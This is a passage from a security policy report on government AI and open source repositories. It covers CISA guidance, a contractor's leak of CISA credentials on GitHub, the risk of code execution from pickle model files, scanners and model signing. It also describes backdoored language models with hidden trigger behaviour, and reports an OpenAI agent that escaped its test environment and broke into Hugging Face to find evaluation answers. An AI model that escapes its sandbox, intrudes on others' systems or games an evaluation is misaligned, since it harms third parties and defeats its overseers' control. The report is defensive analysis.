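This last gap is less serious for a government hub, because the NIST controls behind its authorization to operate already cover matters such as encryption and backups. The levels are most useful as a supplement to those controls for matters specific to repositories, such as upload keys and permanent versions. They omit too much to serve as an agency's entire baseline.

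### The July 2026 guide and its legal basis

CISA's *Open Source Software: Security Principles and Practices* is broader than the maturity levels. It covers how agencies should choose open source software, keep it up to date, contribute to other people's projects and release their own.

The guide stems from Executive Order 14144, which President Biden signed in January 2025 and President Trump amended that June with Executive Order 14306. CyberScoop reports that the amended order directed CISA and other agencies to issue recommendations on open source security. According to *CISA Releases Open Source Software Security Guidance for Agencies* (Jamison, 2026), the Biden order points to the advantages of open source software for agencies, while the Trump order calls for tighter security on federal networks and better management of open source software.

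The orders therefore required CISA to write recommendations but did not require agencies to follow them. The resulting guide is voluntary, so Open Source For You's *CISA Releases Federal Guidance, C4 Framework For Open Source Software* (2026) overstates its force by calling it "standardized rules". An agency's chief information officer could still adopt it as policy, as the Medicare agency did with its checklists.

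In general, CISA considers open source software "no more or less risky" than other software. Its advantage is that agencies can inspect the code themselves instead of relying on a vendor's assurances. But while a vendor is responsible for supplying updates to its product, an agency that uses open source software has to follow the project, find out about new flaws and install the fixes itself. CISA advises agencies to be ready to contribute a fix if the project has not released one, and to replace software that its developers no longer support.

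### Judging a project

To help agencies decide whether to trust a project, CISA created the C4 Framework, which DevOps.com's *open source code just as secure as proprietary software* describes. It has four parts:

- Codebase: how recently the developers updated the code, how many flaws people have found in it, and how many of its dependencies are out of date.
- Community: who maintains the project, how strong that group is, and whether a foundation or a private company is in charge.
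- Conduct: how the project's leaders run it, including whether people can report flaws and whether the leaders follow their own code of conduct.
- Configuration: whether the default settings are secure, and whether there are instructions for highly sensitive systems.

An agency's office of the chief information officer can approve a list of common software libraries in advance, using automated tools to check them, so that staff don't have to repeat this review for every download. It can reserve individual approval for riskier components such as operating systems.

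The method works well for the code that runs Surya, which anyone can inspect on GitHub, but it is harder to apply to the weights. A recent update is weak evidence of their quality, and they have no dependencies of their own to count. The questions about community and conduct are still useful, because NASA and IBM are well-known organizations and a forecaster could ask whether they have a process for handling reports of bad predictions. However, an agency that relies on these answers is judging the developers because it cannot judge the file. This offers little protection if an intruder has taken over a trusted developer's account.

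### Checks before and after publication

CISA recommends that agencies consider open source publication from the start of a project, unless there is a legal, security or operational reason against it. Each agency records its decision in its software inventory. It could probably also add the decision to the metadata it must already produce under the SHARE IT Act, to avoid keeping two lists. But marking a project as withheld for "operational reasons" does not exempt it from the Act.

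According to Help Net Security, CISA advises agencies to search a project for passwords, encryption keys and details of internal systems before they publish it. CISA also advises them to follow secure development practices and choose a suitable open source license. The public repository should contain documentation, instructions for contributors, a policy for reporting flaws and an SBOM. After release, the guide calls for agencies to publish updates, deal with security problems and say clearly when support has ended.

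These checks would improve many AI releases. The readme for Surya's solar wind weights is too short to cover how to report a flaw or how long NASA will maintain the model. An SBOM would list the software libraries that Surya needs, so users could respond quickly to a flaw in one of them.

The list is incomplete for weights, though. A scan for passwords will not reveal whether a model has memorized parts of its training data, and an ordinary SBOM lists software but not datasets. The advice on support is also harder to follow for weights. A developer can often fix a flaw in code by changing a few lines, but may have to retrain a model to correct its behavior. Once people have downloaded the old weights, the agency cannot make them switch to the new ones.

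The guide appeared when some public bodies were becoming less willing to publish code. The VA had decided to close its public repositories, and in Britain, NHS England had also closed repositories. OpenSSF's *Open by Default After AI* (2026) discusses the British government's response, new guidance that keeps public sector code open by default. CISA has taken much the same position.

### When "open source" AI is not open enough

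CISA advises agencies to treat AI models differently from other open source software. A developer can release a model under an open source license without publishing the training data. Before deploying such a model, an agency should check whether it has enough information about how the developer made it, including the data and the training process. If it doesn't, CISA recommends treating the model as proprietary software with incomplete provenance and managing the risk more strictly.

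The usual argument for open source software depends on being able to inspect it. A reviewer has some chance of finding malicious instructions that a programmer hid in source code. But if a developer trains a language model to write insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain agency, nobody will find that rule by reading the weights. The training data might contain the examples that taught the model to do it. Cable and Black argued in 2024 that without the data, users have only a limited ability to understand, verify or reduce a model's vulnerabilities.

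CISA's emphasis has shifted since then. Cable and Black wrote that developers who publish weights without data are responsible for making sure their models' outputs are safe. The 2026 guide is for agencies, so it makes the user responsible for checking. This is more realistic, since CISA has no authority over a foreign company that releases a model, but it gives a difficult job to agencies that may have few AI specialists.

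Few of the most useful models would pass CISA's test, because developers of leading open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, rarely publish all of their training data. They may want to protect trade secrets or have no right to redistribute the text. If almost every good model counts as proprietary software with incomplete provenance, the category does not help an agency choose between them.

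Under this test, CISA only asks agencies to be more cautious with such models and does not ban them. Agencies already use proprietary software every day. An agency might reasonably let staff use such a model to summarize public documents but require much more testing before connecting it to a system that pays benefits. Æva Black, who used to lead CISA's open source work and co-wrote the 2024 post, told CyberScoop that she welcomed the guide, and singled out its recommendations on the risks of unverifiable models on sensitive networks.

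The comparison with proprietary software is also imperfect. A vendor normally has a contract with the agency and supplies updates, whereas the developer of a free model may owe the agency nothing. But an agency can run an open-weight model on its own isolated server and keep the same version for years, which it usually cannot do with a model that a company offers only over the internet.

Access to the training data would not prove that a model is safe either. A large language model learns from far more text than any team could read, and a few poisoned examples would be easy to miss. CISA's guide refers to an example from ordinary software, the severe Log4Shell flaw in a widely used logging program, which went unnoticed in public code for years. Still, researchers with the data can search it for suspicious material and, for smaller models, repeat the training. CISA is right to treat published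 data as valuable evidence, as long as agencies do not take it as proof of safety.

The same reasoning applies to models that agencies share with one another under M-25-21, since the training data often stays with the agency that built the model. If the VA trained a model on patient records and shared the weights with the Medicare agency, the Medicare agency probably could not see the records. Under CISA's test, it should then treat the model as cautiously as one from an outside company. The VA could help by supplying a description of the data, its test results and a record of how it trained the model, but neither the memorandum nor the SHARE IT Act clearly requires it to do so.

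## Exposed credentials: CISA's own GitHub leak

When CISA advised agencies in July 2026 to search their projects for passwords before publication, it had recently dealt with a serious leak of its own. A contractor had kept a large collection of the agency's passwords and keys in a public GitHub repository for six months. Nobody has reported finding AI models among the files, but stolen keys can also open repositories that hold model weights. The incident is unusually well documented because both CISA and the researchers who found the files wrote about it.

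### Six months in public

The contractor worked for Nightwing, a Virginia company, and had administrative access to CISA's software development platform. On November 13, 2025, the contractor created a repository called "Private-CISA" on a personal GitHub account and left it public. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2026), the news site that broke the story, one file held administrative keys to three CISA accounts on AWS GovCloud, Amazon's cloud service for government work. Another listed usernames and passwords for dozens of internal systems. Many of the passwords were the name of the system followed by the year.

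The repository grew to 844 megabytes. GitGuardian's *How we got a CISA GitHub leak taken down in 26 hours* lists build logs, deployment files and backups of internal documents among its contents. GitGuardian, a company that scans public code for secrets, at first suspected a hoax because file names such as "Important AWS Tokens.txt" seemed too good to be true.

The contractor's reasons for doing this aren't entirely clear. CISA said the contractor had copied one of its repositories to set up cloud infrastructure independently and added administrative credentials to the copy. Philippe Caturegli, who runs the security consultancy Seralys and examined the files, suspected that the contractor was using GitHub to synchronize a work laptop with a home computer. Both explanations could be true. Caturegli also told The Stack that the contractor may not have realized the repository was public.

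### Who received the warnings

GitGuardian's automated system emails people when it finds secrets in their public code. By May 13, 2026, it had sent nine emails about the leak without result. The next day Guillaume Valadon, a researcher at the company, studied the files and reported them through an official portal for software flaws, but received only an automatic acknowledgment. He then tried personal contacts and the journalist Brian Krebs, and reached CISA directly on May 15. The repository went offline that day.

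Accounts differ on who received the nine emails. In July, KrebsOnSecurity reported that Valadon said CISA had ignored nine alerts. But GitGuardian's account from May says the emails went to the "commit author", the person who had uploaded the files, and CISA's report also describes the researcher emailing the contractor. The Stack counted seven attempts to contact the account holder, but only over the last two months, so there could still have been nine in total.

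The contractor had used both a personal email address and one associated with CISA, so some of the nine alerts may have gone to a CISA mailbox. Even so, it would have been the contractor's mailbox, and there is no evidence that CISA's security staff saw any of the alerts.

CISA still bears some responsibility for the delay after May 14. It admitted that its reporting channels were "not well defined" and that the portal Valadon tried was meant for flaws affecting the wider security community. It has promised to make problems with its own systems easier to report.

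### Slow replacement of the keys

CISA took its development environment offline, reset the associated credentials and revoked the contractor's access, but some of the leaked keys continued to work. Caturegli had tested the AWS keys and found that they gave administrative access to all three accounts. The AWS keys remained valid for about 48 hours after the repository disappeared, though KrebsOnSecurity later reported that it was more than 48 hours.

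Another key stayed valid longer. In *CISA's Leaked Admin GitHub Token Remained Live*, Dylan Ayrey, who created the leaked-secret scanner TruffleHog, describes logging in on May 20 with the private key of a GitHub App, a program that can act on repositories automatically. The app could read every repository in one of CISA's GitHub organizations and change their security settings. It could also register new machines to run the agency's automated build jobs, so an attacker could have added one and collected the passwords those jobs used. At an agency that trains AI models, a similar key could let an attacker tamper with a model before its release.

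The key had stopped working by May 21, after Ayrey alerted CISA through Krebs. KrebsOnSecurity reported the next day that CISA was still replacing other credentials.

CISA blamed the delay on the complexity of its systems and their connections to federal and industry partners. Ayrey counted more than ten separate replacement procedures, involving at least six vendors. A database password, for example, has to change in the database and in every program that uses it, or those programs stop working.

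CISA also had no playbook of its own for an incident involving GitHub and cloud services, and had to write one while it was dealing with the leak. It had already given civilian agencies step-by-step procedures for responding to an attack in its *Cybersecurity Incident & Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2021).

### Whether anyone misused the files

CISA's report states that the leaked credentials "were not used outside of CISA's environments" and that no customer or mission data was exposed. CISA bases both findings on its logs.

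The first finding is hard to interpret because Caturegli and Ayrey both logged in with leaked keys, and CISA's report doesn't mention their logins. CISA may mean that nobody used the keys to enter another organization's systems, or it may not count researchers who were trying to help. If it means that no outsider used the keys at all, the finding is wrong.

The second finding covers only "customer or mission data." It leaves out the repository's internal code and documentation, which showed how CISA had arranged its cloud accounts and networks. CISA can replace a password in minutes or days, but rebuilding a network is much harder, so this information could remain useful to an attacker for years.

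CISA's logs also can't show everyone who copied the files from GitHub. GitHub publishes a live feed of changes to public repositories, and Ayrey told KrebsOnSecurity there was evidence that attackers monitor it. There is no public evidence that a hostile group used the CISA keys, but the agency should assume that someone else has a copy of the repository.

### Why deleting a file is not enough

Git, the version control program that GitHub is built around, stores a project as a series of snapshots called commits. Deleting a file creates a new snapshot without it and leaves the earlier ones unchanged. Suppose a NASA programmer uploads a training script with a cloud password in it on Monday and removes the password on Tuesday. Anyone who copies the repository on Wednesday still gets Monday's snapshot and can read the password. In Private-CISA, the current files took up 498 megabytes, and history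 and related data took up the other 346.

The programmer could rewrite the history to remove the password from every snapshot. But GitHub's *Removing sensitive data from a repository* warns that the old commits may survive in other people's copies, in cached pages on GitHub and in pull requests, which are proposals to change the code. Even deleting the whole repository may not help. Ayrey's company, Truffle Security, reconstructed Private-CISA after the takedown from public records of GitHub activity.

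The only reliable remedy is to replace the password so that the leaked one no longer works. GitHub tells users to consider any secret compromised once they have uploaded it, but many don't follow this advice. When Truffle Security tracked 10,000 secrets leaked on GitHub, 74% were still valid a month later. In more than half of the cases where developers removed the file, they never replaced the key. The company makes a tool for finding live keys, so it has an interest in such figures, but CISA's experience fits them.

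Replacement does not work for confidential model weights, because an agency cannot recall a stolen copy.

### Scanning before upload

GitHub's push protection feature can block many secrets before they become public. When a user uploads new commits, GitHub checks them for text that looks like a known type of key or password, and rejects the upload if it finds any. Ordinary secret scanning checks files already in the repository, which an attacker may have copied by then.

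Push protection has been on by default for new public repositories in personal accounts since March 2024, according to GitHub's *Secret scanning and push protection are enabled by default* (2024). But the repository's administrator, normally the owner on a personal account, can turn it off. The Private-CISA logs show that the contractor turned it off, and GitGuardian found explicit instructions for disabling secret scanning among the files.

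GitHub's *Keeping secrets out of public repositories* (2024) recommends leaving push protection on but confirms that users can bypass a single block or disable the feature entirely. GitHub allows this partly because a scanner can be wrong. For example, a programmer might need to upload a fake key for a test and would be stuck without a way past the block.

An agency has more control over repositories it owns, but it has to use it. GitHub's *About push protection* explains that, by default, anyone who can change a protected repository can bypass a block by giving a reason. GitHub then records the bypass and sends an alert. If only the user's personal protection is on, a bypass raises no alert. After the leak, the technology journalist James Wilson pointed out that an organization can set a policy to prevent its staff from disabling the protection.

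Scanners also miss some secrets. One of the leaked credentials was a token for a security vendor's service that had been encoded several times. Ayrey reports that GitHub's scanner doesn't detect secrets encoded this way, although TruffleHog does. A password made from a system's name and the year would also be hard to recognize because it looks like ordinary text.

### Credentials that expire

A credential that expires quickly does less damage when scanning fails. If the contractor had uploaded a key in November that expired after an hour, it would have been useless to anyone who found it in May. But six of the leaked tokens for CISA's store of software packages were set to expire between November 2026 and April 2027. If CISA had not intervened, some would have worked for almost a year after the takedown.

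An attacker who watches GitHub's live feed might use even a short-lived key within minutes. Systems that issue temporary passes also often rely on a permanent key to request them. The GitHub App key that Ayrey tested was a permanent key of this kind, and it could sign new login requests until CISA revoked it. The Trusted Publishers method in the 2024 maturity levels does not need such a key.

### Controls for a baseline

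The first control to consider is a rule that agency code must stay in accounts the agency owns, where it can enforce its settings and remove access for people who leave. The rule alone would probably not have stopped this leak, since the contractor had access to CISA's repositories and copied files out of them. The agency would also need a technical block on uploads to other accounts.

Technical controls can block some uploads to personal GitHub accounts, so Adam Boileau, who hosts a security podcast with Wilson, seems too pessimistic in doubting that any control could stop someone from using one. CISA has since used security software on its computers to limit uploads to public repositories, while still letting developers download public code. A reader of KrebsOnSecurity also pointed out that an organization can configure its network to block GitHub accounts it doesn't manage. Neither measure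 would stop an upload from a home computer, but either could have stopped the leak if the contractor uploaded the files from a computer or network that CISA controlled. The public evidence doesn't establish whether that happened.

Mandatory scanning would have reduced the damage. CISA admitted that secrets had also got into its own private repositories, and if scanning had kept them out, the contractor would have had fewer to copy. Scanning could not have covered the contractor's personal account, and the contractor would still have had the administrative credentials and the password list, which was apparently exported from a web browser.

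Monitoring public sites for agency material would have shortened the leak, perhaps enough to prevent the worst of it. A GitHub search for "CISA" might have found the repository, which had the agency's name in its title. GitGuardian began sending warnings at least several weeks before the takedown, and Truffle Security found that some of the most sensitive secrets did not appear until late April. CISA's security staff could probably have closed the repository before then if they had received the early warnings. Agencies therefore need to arrange for scanning companies to send alerts to a staffed address as well as to the person who made the mistake.

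Rehearsing key replacement would have shortened the time the leaked keys worked, though it would not have prevented the leak or shortened the time it was public. Replacing keys quickly is becoming more important. *Hackers enlist Artex to scan GitHub repositories for exposed secrets* (Jones, 2026) describes a Microsoft report on attackers who use AI agents to search public repositories for keys. In one case, the attackers used stolen credentials to take data from an organization's cloud storage and abuse its AI services.

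A baseline could give agencies a few hours to disable leaked administrative keys and up to three days to disable other leaked credentials. CISA would have missed both deadlines. Agencies would find them hard to meet at first, because disabling a key can interrupt the services that depend on it. They could prepare by recording which systems use each key and replacing some keys on a schedule, so that staff discover these problems before an emergency.

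All of these rules would have to cover contractors. In a May letter to CISA, Hassan (2026), a Democratic senator, asked which security requirements applied under the contract. In June, Grassley (2026), the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked for CISA's policies on contractors' use of platforms like GitHub. CISA answered neither question in its July report.

### Whether CISA should still set the standard

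Critics say the leak makes CISA a poor choice to set security standards for others. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote that the leak "undermines CISA's credibility" and suggested that the agency had a weak security culture or could not manage its contractors. They also connected the leak to CISA's staff losses, although no one has shown that the losses caused it.

CISA's own admissions are the strongest evidence for this view. It acknowledged secrets in its private repositories, a missing playbook and slow key replacement, which one careless contractor can't explain. CISA also depends on voluntary guidance, so it needs other agencies to trust its judgment. A chief information officer who sees CISA ignoring basic precautions may be less willing to spend money on following its advice.

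But the failures don't make CISA's advice wrong. The agency now knows from experience how hard it is to replace dozens of keys at once, and it published what it learned. GitGuardian praised the report and said that, to Valadon's knowledge, no national cybersecurity agency had previously advocated scanning for secrets in public. GitGuardian sells such scanning, so it has a commercial reason to welcome the report, but few organizations describe their own mistakes in this much detail.

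The leak may also be evidence that advice fails without enforcement. The contractor switched off a protection that GitHub recommended and left nine warnings unanswered. Lack of training doesn't seem to explain this. Krebs noted in a comment below the first article that the repository included certificates from about a dozen security courses the contractor had passed.

This is the more useful lesson, but it is a stronger argument for technical enforcement than for another written rule. Federal security law and NIST controls on protecting passwords already applied to CISA's systems. The contractor would have learned nothing new from another binding order to keep secrets out of public repositories. An order that required agencies to block uploads, lock their scanning settings and prove that they could replace keys on time would have been more likely to help.

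CISA could still write such an order, but it should not be the only judge of its own compliance. An outside body, such as the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general, could check whether CISA meets the deadlines it sets for others.

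## Model files: unsafe formats, hidden changes and signatures

An attacker with a leaked access key could replace a file in a model repository. The new file might contain code that takes over any computer that opens it, or weights that make the model behave differently. Agencies can prevent most hidden code by choosing a safer file format, and they can detect a replaced file with a digital signature. It is much harder to find harmful behavior that was already in the weights when the developer signed them.

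### Formats that can run code

While a model is running, its weights are stored in memory as large tables of numbers. To share the model, a developer has to save these tables to disk with enough information for another computer to rebuild them.

Most AI developers work in Python, which includes a tool called pickle for saving objects to files. Pickle can save almost any Python object, which made it popular with AI libraries such as PyTorch. It is this flexible because a pickle file is a small program. Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *DITTO* that Python carries out the file's instructions one by one, and that some of them import a function from elsewhere on the computer and call it. In an ordinary model file, that function might build an empty table and fill it with weights. An attacker can instead choose a function that runs operating system commands. Python calls it while the file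 is loading, before the user has used the model.

The attacker's code has the same permissions as the program that opened the file. If a government scientist opened a malicious model on a work computer, the code could read any passwords or confidential weights that the scientist could read. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces public warnings about pickle back to 2011.

Hugging Face released a safer format, safetensors, in September 2022. A safetensors file begins by listing each table's name, dimensions, number type, and where its data starts and ends. The rest of the file is raw numbers, which the computer copies into memory when it loads a table. The format has no instruction for calling a function. Independent auditors have examined it.

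Hugging Face also offers a tool that converts PyTorch models to safetensors, according to *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025). Converting a model usually involves opening the original file, so an agency should do it on an isolated computer.

Safetensors protects only the weights file. Some models come with their own Python code, which can still be malicious. The format also does not distinguish tampered weights from genuine ones.

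### How many models still use pickle

Kellas and colleagues studied Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month. In March 2025, 44.9% of them contained pickle files. Many of these also offered a safetensors copy, but people downloaded repositories with only pickle models more than 400 million times a month.

Qin and colleagues found a much lower figure, 9.3%, among 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The publishers of the pickle files included OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. The earlier study counted popular repositories of any age and this one counted only new ones, so comparing the two figures doesn't show how much pickle use changed in a year. Newer models probably use safer formats more often, but agencies will keep encountering pickle files for years because people still use older models.

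Developers who convert a model to safetensors often leave the pickle file in place for people with older software. A program may then open the pickle file even though a safe copy is available. An agency that wants to avoid pickle therefore has to check both that a safetensors version exists and that its software loads that version.

PyTorch has tried to make pickle safer with a restricted loader, the default since version 2.6, which refuses to call any function outside an approved list. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that had only pickle models and found that 15.4% contained a model the loader would reject. Some library developers turn the restriction off to keep such models working, which leaves their users unprotected.

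Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a tool that analyzes each AI library's code to create an approved list for that library. The tool blocked all 84 malicious models in their test but also rejected about a fifth of the 252 harmless ones. An agency could accept that rate if it had time to convert the rejected models, but a user who just needs a model to work may well turn the protection off.

### What scanners catch

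Most scanners read a model file without running it and look for functions that an attacker might use. Hugging Face uses one of these, PickleScan. In *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, Ali and Case (2026) compared four such scanners with their own tool, ModelShield, which opens each model on an isolated machine and monitors what the model does to files, networks and other programs.

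Ali and Case used the PickleBall test files and then searched 145,000 recently uploaded models on three public platforms. ModelShield found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face, and Ali and Case ran the other scanners on those 41.

| Scanner | Malicious test files caught (of 84) | Harmless test files wrongly flagged (of 252) | Malicious models from Hugging Face caught (of 41) |
|---|---|---|---|
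| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |
| ModelShield | 47 | 0 | 41 |

PickleScan caught 94% of the test files but only 56% of the models from Hugging Face. It relies partly on a list of dangerous functions, and attackers can choose functions that are not on the list. Fickling did badly on the test files because it could not read PyTorch's packaging format.

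ModelShield's perfect score in the last column means little, because ModelShield selected those 41 models. The test files are a fairer comparison, and ModelShield missed 37 of them. Of those 37, one was harmless despite its label, and 23 ran without doing any damage, such as files that only printed a message. Most of the others were broken or needed software that the test machine lacked. An agency might still want to block a file that only prints a message, because an attacker could be testing whether the method works.

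Ali and Case also ran the four conventional scanners on 10,000 of the models. Together the scanners flagged 565, but only 8 were malicious, so staff would have had to review about 70 alerts to find each real threat. ModelShield caught 5 of the 8.

Qin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms with DITTO, a scanner that traces a pickle file's instructions without running the dangerous ones, then uses a language model to judge whether each suspicious function has a legitimate use in that file. On their own collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious models, DITTO caught every malicious model and wrongly flagged 0.7% of the harmless ones, while PickleScan wrongly flagged 28.7%. At PickleScan's rate, an agency that took in 200 harmless pickle models would get about 57 false alarms.

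DITTO's accuracy depends on the language model it uses. When Qin and colleagues replaced the default model with OpenAI's small GPT-4.1-nano, the scanner missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. An agency would have to repeat its tests whenever it changed the language model.

Simple checks are useful too. Comparing expected and actual file sizes would have exposed a supposed language model uploaded in March 2026. Its weights should have taken up about 300 megabytes, but the weights file was only 10 kilobytes and contained code that gave an attacker control of the user's computer. According to Ali and Case, none of the platform's scanners flagged it, and people downloaded it 108 times in three days.

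### Checking a 14-gigabyte model for changes

Suppose the VA trains a language model to answer questions about benefit rules and shares it with the Medicare agency. The model has 7 billion weights at 2 bytes each, so it takes up about 14 gigabytes. The VA splits the weights into three files and adds a small settings file.

The OpenSSF Model Signing specification (OMS) describes how to protect all of these files with one signature. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, explain the format, and the free signing software follows these steps:

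1. The VA's computer calculates a hash of each file. With the common SHA-256 method, a hash has 64 characters, however large the file is.
2. The software makes a list that pairs each file's name with its hash.
3. The VA signs the list with a private key, which it keeps secret. The software saves the list and signature in a separate file and leaves the model files unchanged.
4. The Medicare agency downloads everything and uses the VA's public key to check that the VA signed this exact list.
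5. The agency's computer recalculates the hashes from the downloaded files and compares them with the list.

Suppose an intruder at the hosting company changes one weight in the second file. The file's size stays the same, but its hash changes. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| File | Size | Hash in the signed list | Hash after download |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, part 1 | 5 GB | 8c41…e7 | 8c41…e7 |
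| Weights, part 2 | 5 GB | 2fd9…03 | b76a…5c |
| Weights, part 3 | 4 GB | 91ee…4a | 91ee…4a |
| Settings | 2 KB | d005…b8 | d005…b8 |

If the software reports a mismatch, the agency should not load the model. The check takes about 28 seconds on a disk that reads 500 megabytes a second.

The intruder could put the new hash in the list, but then the VA's signature would no longer match. The intruder could also sign the altered list with a different key. That signature would be valid but from the wrong signer, so the Medicare agency must specify in advance whose signature it expects. It must also reject unsigned models, or the intruder could delete the signature. Adding an extra file would fail too, because the file would not be on the list.

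The intruder could still replace the model with an older version that the VA had signed before finding a serious flaw in it. The files would pass every check, so agencies also need a current list of approved versions.

### The current version and who uses it

The specification appears to be at version 1.0, the number given in OpenSSF's *AI/ML Security Working Group* (2026). The signing software is numbered separately, and its latest release as of May 2026 was Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025). The software is still listed as "alpha", an early stage of development. In July 2026 Mihai Maruseac, who leads the OpenSSF working group behind the project, said that version 1.2 would come soon, but it does not appear to have been released yet.

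Agencies can sign models with their own keys or certificates, or with a key on a hardware device. The project recommends Sigstore, a service that lets a developer sign by logging in to an existing account. Sigstore issues a short-lived certificate and records the signing in a public log. The developer has no permanent signing key to leak, and an agency can watch the log for signatures it did not make. An agency could run a private copy of the service for a model whose existence is sensitive, which the software has supported since version 1.1.

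Large companies have begun to adopt the system. NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* states that the company has signed all its own models in the NGC catalog since March 2025. IBM and Cohere have adopted it too, according to OpenSSF's *2026 Q1 AI/ML WG and model signing project* (2026). But a signature protects only people who check it. Maruseac hopes that libraries such as PyTorch will eventually check signatures automatically and refuse to load any model that fails the check.

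### What a signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with access to the signer's key or account signed the files, and that nobody has changed them since. It does not prove that the model is accurate, suitable for a particular job or even harmless, since a criminal can validly sign a malicious model.

A signature also doesn't show what happened before the signing. Maruseac gave the example of interns who sabotaged other interns' model training by altering a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through. If nobody noticed, the developer would sign the damaged model. Signing each checkpoint as the training system saves it would leave less time for such tampering, but it would not help if someone had already poisoned the training data.

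Version 2 of the specification should let developers record more of a model's history. Maruseac said on OpenSSF's podcast *What's in the SOSS?* (2026) that the current format allows only one kind of statement per file, so a model with a long history could need dozens of signature files. The new format would combine them. The VA could sign a statement that one model is a compressed copy of another, or that a model achieved a certain score on a test. These would still be the VA's claims, but other agencies could hold the VA accountable for them.

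### Behavior hidden in the weights

Neither PickleScan nor ModelShield would detect a language model that gives bad advice whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. Such a model could be stored in a safetensors file, run no unusual code and behave normally in almost every conversation. Maruseac said that people cannot tell from the weights whether a model is malicious and find out only when they run it.

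Researchers have had some success in identifying hidden objectives under favorable conditions. In an experiment that Anthropic published in March 2025, researchers trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to work out what it was. The three teams that had both the weights and the training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed.

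In February 2026, Microsoft researchers described a scanner for backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that a particular phrase triggers. A model with a backdoor tends to memorize the examples that taught it the behavior. The scanner prompts the model to repeat memorized text, then tests whether any piece of that text works as the trigger. It needs access to the weights and works best when the trigger always produces much the same response.

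This is encouraging for agencies that share weights, but they often withhold the training data, so a receiving agency would be worse off than the three successful teams. Both studies were also limited to language models, so neither offers a ready-made way to check whether someone has altered Surya to underestimate large solar flares.

Ordinary testing can find broader changes. The NSA and its partners recommend testing a model's performance before use and periodically afterward, according to TechInformed's summary of their information sheet on AI supply chains. Comparing versions of Surya on past solar flares would probably catch one that underestimates every large flare. But testing a language model with ten thousand ordinary questions could easily miss a backdoor that responds to one rare phrase. A baseline should therefore require behavior tests but not treat a pass as proof of safety.

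### The break-in at Hugging Face

The host of a model repository can itself be compromised, as Hugging Face was in July 2026. The intruder, an autonomous AI agent, got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face found unauthorized access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials that its services used. When it published its first account on July 16, it was still assessing whether the intrusion had affected customer data.

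Five days later, OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the incident had happened during an evaluation of its own models. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards to test how well the models could find and exploit security flaws, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (2026). The agent escaped its test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for answers to the evaluation, although OpenAI had not told it to attack the company. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a Reuters report that OpenAI did not notice the intrusion at first.

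Hugging Face fixed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the incident to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens. It tried to analyze the attack with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the material because it contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own servers and analyzed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

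The company recommends having such a model ready before an incident. That is good advice for agencies too, but they would have to start early, because CISA's stricter advice on models without published training data would probably apply.

The company's first report found no evidence of tampering with public models. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes later findings that no unauthorized code change or software package had reached users and that nobody had copied a database in bulk. Dubach points out that these findings are limited. For example, logs that show no bulk copying do not prove that no data left the company.

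NASA's users had to rely largely on Hugging Face's investigation to know Surya was still genuine. If NASA had signed the weights, users could have checked them with NASA's public key. An intruder at the host could not use that key to forge a signature. Users would need to run the check on their own computers, because a "verified" badge on the website is only as trustworthy as the website. A signature would not have protected the stolen credentials or the internal datasets.

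Former officials expect something similar to happen to a federal agency. Bob Costello, a former chief information officer of CISA, told Nextgov/FCW that it could begin with an authorized security test that goes wrong. A former federal chief information officer, speaking anonymously, compared the agent to a hunting dog and advised agencies to make sure the back gate is closed. Paul Nakasone, a former NSA director who now sits on OpenAI's board, called the episode "an inflection point" and asked how defenders could catch up.

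Several security executives in the same article were more specific about the weak points, which include aging networks and contractors with access to both federal and commercial systems. One executive, whose company sells security products, guessed that the odds of a comparable federal incident were seven in ten. The agent mostly used familiar methods, such as stealing credentials and moving between connected systems, so familiar defenses still apply. But it worked faster than a person could, which gives defenders less time to react.

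### Controls for model files

A baseline could start by requiring agencies to publish new weights in safetensors or another data-only format. It could temporarily exempt older pickle models while agencies convert them, test whether the converted models give the same results, and remove the pickle copies from normal use. Agencies should also review any Python code that comes with a model, since the format rule does not cover it.

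Agencies should scan every model from outside before anyone opens it on a normal work computer. The best approach is to use a conventional scanner and then run the model on an isolated machine that holds no passwords or sensitive data, because each method catches files that the other misses. ModelShield took about 12 seconds for a typical model, so speed is not a serious obstacle. Reviewing the alerts will take much more staff time, but an agency could reduce that work by refusing pickle files.

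The break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to isolate the scanner from the rest of the repository as well. Operators who process strangers' files have to assume that one of those files will eventually get past their defenses. An intruder who takes over the scanning machine gains much less if it cannot reach the stored weights or the signing system.

The training system should sign the agency's own model files as soon as training and testing are complete. The signature should belong to the project or agency, so it stays valid after an employee leaves. People who can change the weights should not be able to approve a release alone. Otherwise, an intruder who took over one scientist's account could produce an altered model with a genuine signature.

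The receiving agency should verify the signature when it downloads the model and again each time it loads it, because someone could alter the copy on the agency's server in the meantime. For a very large model, checking at every load would delay each start by many minutes. The agency could instead keep the verified copy in storage that nobody can change, which Maruseac also mentioned. In either case, the software should stop if the check fails. A warning that staff can dismiss would have the same weakness as GitHub's push protection.

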